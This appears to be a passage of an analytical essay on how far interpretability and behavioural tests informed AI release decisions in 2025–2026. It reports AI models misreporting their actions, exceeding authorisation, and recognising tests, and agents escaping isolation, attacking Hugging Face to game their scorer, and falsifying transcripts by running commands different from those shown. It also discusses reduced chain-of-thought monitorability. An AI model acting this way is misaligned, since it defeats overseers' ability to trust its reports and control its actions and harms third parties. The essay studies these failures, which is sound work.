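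OpenAI released Astra anyway, based on behavioural tests in which it respected security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the monitor may have caught less of Astra's misbehaviour because its reasoning was less revealing. If, hypothetically, each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases from Sol but only 40 from Astra, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since OpenAI's monitors can look at a model's actions as well as its reasoning, but the drop in monitorability makes the comparison harder to interpret. Transformer adds that Astra was remarkably good at recognising tests, which raises a doubt about its alignment results that Anthropic had also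 investigated in its own models.

OpenAI's overview does not report any test of Astra's activations, but it concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. This is a strong statement of the need for something like interpretability, from a company that had preferred to monitor the chain of thought, a method that had just become less reliable.

Google has disclosed less than Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's card of about 150 pages with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which often mentions a test without giving the result. He notes that Anthropic also does this in several places. Google DeepMind's researchers had expected probes to be useful for monitoring advanced models, but readers are unlikely to learn from such a brief overview whether evidence from inside Gemini 3 Pro affected its release.

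### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking first.

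According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Part of the problem was that it would sometimes keep going without asking permission and use outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* gives much the same account. All three articles draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report, so they do not confirm one another.

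They describe behavioural evidence. OpenAI compared what the model did with what it had permission to do and with what it told the user afterwards. None of them mentions the model's internals. This is the clearest case here of safety evidence stopping a release, and it seems to have needed no interpretability. But the case was relatively easy because the model misbehaved during the tests, whereas a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would have passed.

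OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the change. Interpretability might be more useful for that, since researchers could compare features in the two versions, as Anthropic did with snapshots of Sonnet 4.5.

### An investigation based on transcripts

The most detailed outside investigation of misbehaving AI agents, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also depended on what the agents did and wrote. It examined an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents' ability to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the Redwood Research employee who argued with Krueger about partial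 interpretability in 2022.

They spent six days at OpenAI. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. From this they could work out a good deal about the agents' motives. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the program that would score them. The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also joined the attack after writing that it was outside the scope of their assignment.

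Activations were not among the investigators' main sources, and much of this work did not require them, because the agents had written down their plans. But the agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check that they had solved the task honestly, so they researched how to fake, edit or delete them. One technique that worked was running a different command from the one shown in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsification in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

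This result complicates the comparison with business accounts in ARCHES, since the agents were in effect trying to falsify the accounts. A record of activations would help only if the agents could not access it and investigators could search it. The investigators already had more text than they could read, and they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse it.

### How far outsiders can look

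In 2020 Critch hoped that interpretability would help rival institutions trust one another. That would require outsiders to be able to examine a model themselves, or at least check the developer's findings about it. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, but Anthropic itself did the analysis of the model's internals in the system card. Readers have to trust the company that its feature labels are accurate.

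The Hugging Face investigation shows how sensitive even transcripts can be. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. To protect intellectual property, it also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the investigators' private report had included over a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praise the company for sharing so much. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting choices. In a comment on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a critic argued that companies should give investigators the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

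According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require outsiders to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also find out what happens when parts of that data are removed. These requests are demanding, but none is specifically for access to activations, perhaps because METR expects to learn more from the training data. Even this access would fall far short of the mutual inspection that Critch had in mind.

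### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual method to a medical scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie, desire for power or vulnerability to jailbreaks. He said he would bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years. The 2027 goal is therefore more ambitious than his own forecast, unless detecting most problems is much easier than developing the full method.

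As of October 2026, it is too early to say that Anthropic has missed the target, but it does not look close to meeting it. In the audits of planted flaws, tools that read activations often did worse than careful questioning. The features Anthropic studied in Sonnet 4.5 only weakly predicted misbehaviour. But tests of models' internals have at least become a regular part of testing at Anthropic. Amodei had expected them to become a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models.

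*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a personal post written in response to Amodei's essay, disputes the common argument that interpretability research offers a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, a view its author once held. The post originally criticized the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but the author later acknowledged that Amodei had not made so strong a claim. The disagreement matters for ARCHES because finding "most model problems" is a lower standard than the one Critch and Krueger set. A method that met it would be extremely useful to a developer but could still miss the problem that made a powerful system impossible to survive.

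Amodei did not want governments to require such scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should require. He instead proposed requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Anthropic voluntarily discloses something like this in its cards, and comparing them with Google's document suggests how much readers depend on what a developer chooses to disclose.

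### Faster development, slower understanding

Critch and Krueger had warned that transparency tools might speed up AI development and then fail on systems close to prepotence. There is some evidence of a commercial motive for interpretability research. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too. He gave the example of mortgage decisions, which lenders must explain by law and so cannot leave to a model that nobody understands. If interpretability removed that obstacle, it would widen the market for AI and bring in more money for AI development.

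Whatever the motives, there is little sign so far that the pace of development has depended on understanding the models. Amodei's essay describes capabilities advancing quickly even though people do not understand how the models work. If Fortune is right about Astra, OpenAI adopted a more efficient design without waiting for better understanding, even though the design may make reasoning harder to read. Interpretability could still speed up development in less visible ways. A developer that finds reward hacking during training can correct it and produce a more useful model, and one that trusts its tests more may release sooner. Measuring this would require comparing development with and without the tools, which is hardly possible from published system cards.

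The other half of the warning, that the tools might fail on the strongest systems, has more support, though none of these systems is known to be close to prepotent. Anthropic can still run sparse autoencoders on its most capable models, but the results fall short of what developers need to know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* concludes that interpretability still trails capabilities, and contrasts the five to ten years that Amodei expected with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and describe applying its methods to designs other than transformers as an open problem.

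Astra shows how a model's capabilities can grow while its developer's ability to understand it declines. It is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra in the same month it reported being less able to read the model's reasoning.
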